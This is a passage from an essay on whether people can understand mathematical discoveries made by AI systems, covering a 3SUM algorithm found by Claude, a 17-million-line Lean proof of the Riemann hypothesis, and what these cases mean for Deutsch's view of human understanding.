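Three pairs lead to the same cubic, just as the formula sends three points to the same place. But if you know the linear part was close to *x* − 1, you can work out exactly what it was, because only one of the cubic's roots is near 1. So multiplication, like the staircase, gives neighbouring pairs different results but can give distant pairs the same one.

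Pairs of this kind form a space with too many dimensions, so the remaining step is to cut it down to a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that a particular kind of cut works, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. He can therefore follow the whole counterexample and explain most of it. He wrote the post within days of the announcement, drawing on a geometric explanation that others had already found.

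### A proof that its readers improved

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. A related problem, finding the shortest route between every two places on a map, takes about *n*³ steps for *n* places. After decades without a substantial improvement, many theorists assumed that none was possible and used this assumption to argue that other problems are hard too.

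*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with methods that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. For a list of a million numbers, the first method cuts the steps by only about 1%, ignoring other overhead, so the result matters for theory rather than for everyday computing.

Claude discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some methods in cryptography, but it produced the algorithm instead, with no human input during the session. Anthropic then shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success.

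The main idea is fairly simple. Both problems reduce to filling in some of the entries in a huge table, where each entry combines a row of one table with a column of another. Known fast methods fill in the whole table. The new algorithm starts with one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. This wouldn't save enough with most fast methods, but Coppersmith's relies on an identity with an unusually suitable structure.

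Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the algorithm, strengthened it, and replaced part of the original argument with steps that researchers already knew. They also devised a version that can answer questions about individual entries without knowing in advance which ones will be asked about. These changes are good evidence that they understood the discovery, because they could adapt it as well as repeat it. They had also finished the paper before Anthropic used a computer to check its main results. However, they were unusually well prepared, and Claude helped them with the writing and with checking details.

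People have built on other machine discoveries just as quickly. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. The Decoder reports that people adapted the technique and disproved another major conjecture in just a week.

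### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. This implies that the number of primes up to any large number stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had discovered with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

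*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Lean proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that people still have to make sure the theorem in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but this is far less work than reading the proof.

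Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument in ordinary language. He first said that one would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. As Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the real figure is about 60,000. At ten pages a day, one person would need more than 16 years to read them all. A hundred mathematicians could divide the pages and finish in about two months, but each would have read only 1% of the argument. They could check the proof this way, since each page only has to be right, but they couldn't explain how the whole proof works.

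| | Jacobian counterexample | 3SUM algorithm | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Followed by people | Yes | Yes | Not as a whole |
| Explained by people | Mostly | Yes | Not yet |
| Found by | People working with AI | AI | A mathematician working with AI |

Landymore described the proof as basically incomprehensible only a week after its release, and this version may be much longer than the shortest good explanation. A computer will accept a proof however roundabout it is, and Alpöge bets that most of this one is unnecessary. The proof will support Deutsch's view if mathematicians reduce it to a few hundred pages built on a handful of ideas. If decades of work still leave tens of thousands of pages that nobody can shorten, it will look more like an explanation with too many separate parts for any person to hold in mind.

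AI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis earlier in 2026 gives some reason for optimism. That hypothesis is a weaker statement about the same zeros. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

People have also made progress in understanding proofs that were hard to read at first. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague used AI to prove that the equations for a frictionless fluid can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Lean confirmed the proof, but the models' English explanation was barely readable, so the pair began working through the steps and rewriting them for other researchers.

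Machines could do some of this work. Anthropic published an earlier, partial result about the zeros along with a shorter note on the proof and Claude's explanation of how it had reached the result. A model's account of its own steps may be wrong, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1. But an explanation of a theorem can be good even if nobody found the theorem that way, as with the square of dots.

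### Asking authors to explain their work

With AI, someone could publish a correct proof without understanding it. Computers can check some of these proofs, but reviewers also have to judge which ideas matter. A conference or journal could therefore ask for a video of an author explaining the work.

A video would test whether an author can explain a result, which neither a correct proof nor a computer check can show. The test would be imperfect, because an author could rehearse an explanation that a model had written. Answers to follow-up questions would be harder to fake, especially if the questions were about what would happen if an assumption changed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams clearly could answer such questions, since their paper discusses which parts of the method should extend to other problems and which might not.

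### What this means for Deutsch's view

The mathematical cases fit Deutsch's view fairly well. Specialists often explained much of a machine's discovery within weeks or months of work, using concepts they already had or could easily build. In none of these cases have experts shown a concept to be beyond their reach, a possibility that McGinn's idea of cognitive closure allows. The Riemann proof is opaque now, as are many new proofs by people.

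However, learning an explanation is easier than creating one, and Deutsch claims that people can do both. Alman and Vassilevska Williams understood the 3SUM algorithm once they had it, but had not found it when they tried similar approaches. Deutsch could argue that people would eventually have found the algorithm, and perhaps they would, but understanding it afterwards doesn't show that.

Today's systems are also an easy test. They learned much of their mathematics from people, and a person could follow each step of a proof in Lean. AlphaZero relies less on human ideas, but it only plays board games. A superintelligence might build new concepts on top of other new concepts until even an expert needed decades to catch up. Even if human understanding has limits, we would expect people to learn from machines that are only a little ahead.

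Today's systems, though, are worse at explaining than at proving. Buckmaster had to rewrite a barely readable explanation, and Alpöge said he couldn't produce anything readable. So some of the difficulty comes from poor teaching rather than the limits of the people trying to learn. A superintelligence would by definition be far better than people at teaching, so its discoveries might be easier to learn than a present-day proof of the same length.

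Even if people could understand any discovery a machine makes, they might not have time to learn them all. Suppose ten experts need a year to explain each one. A field with a thousand experts can then explain a hundred a year. If machines make a thousand discoveries a year, nine out of ten will go unexplained.
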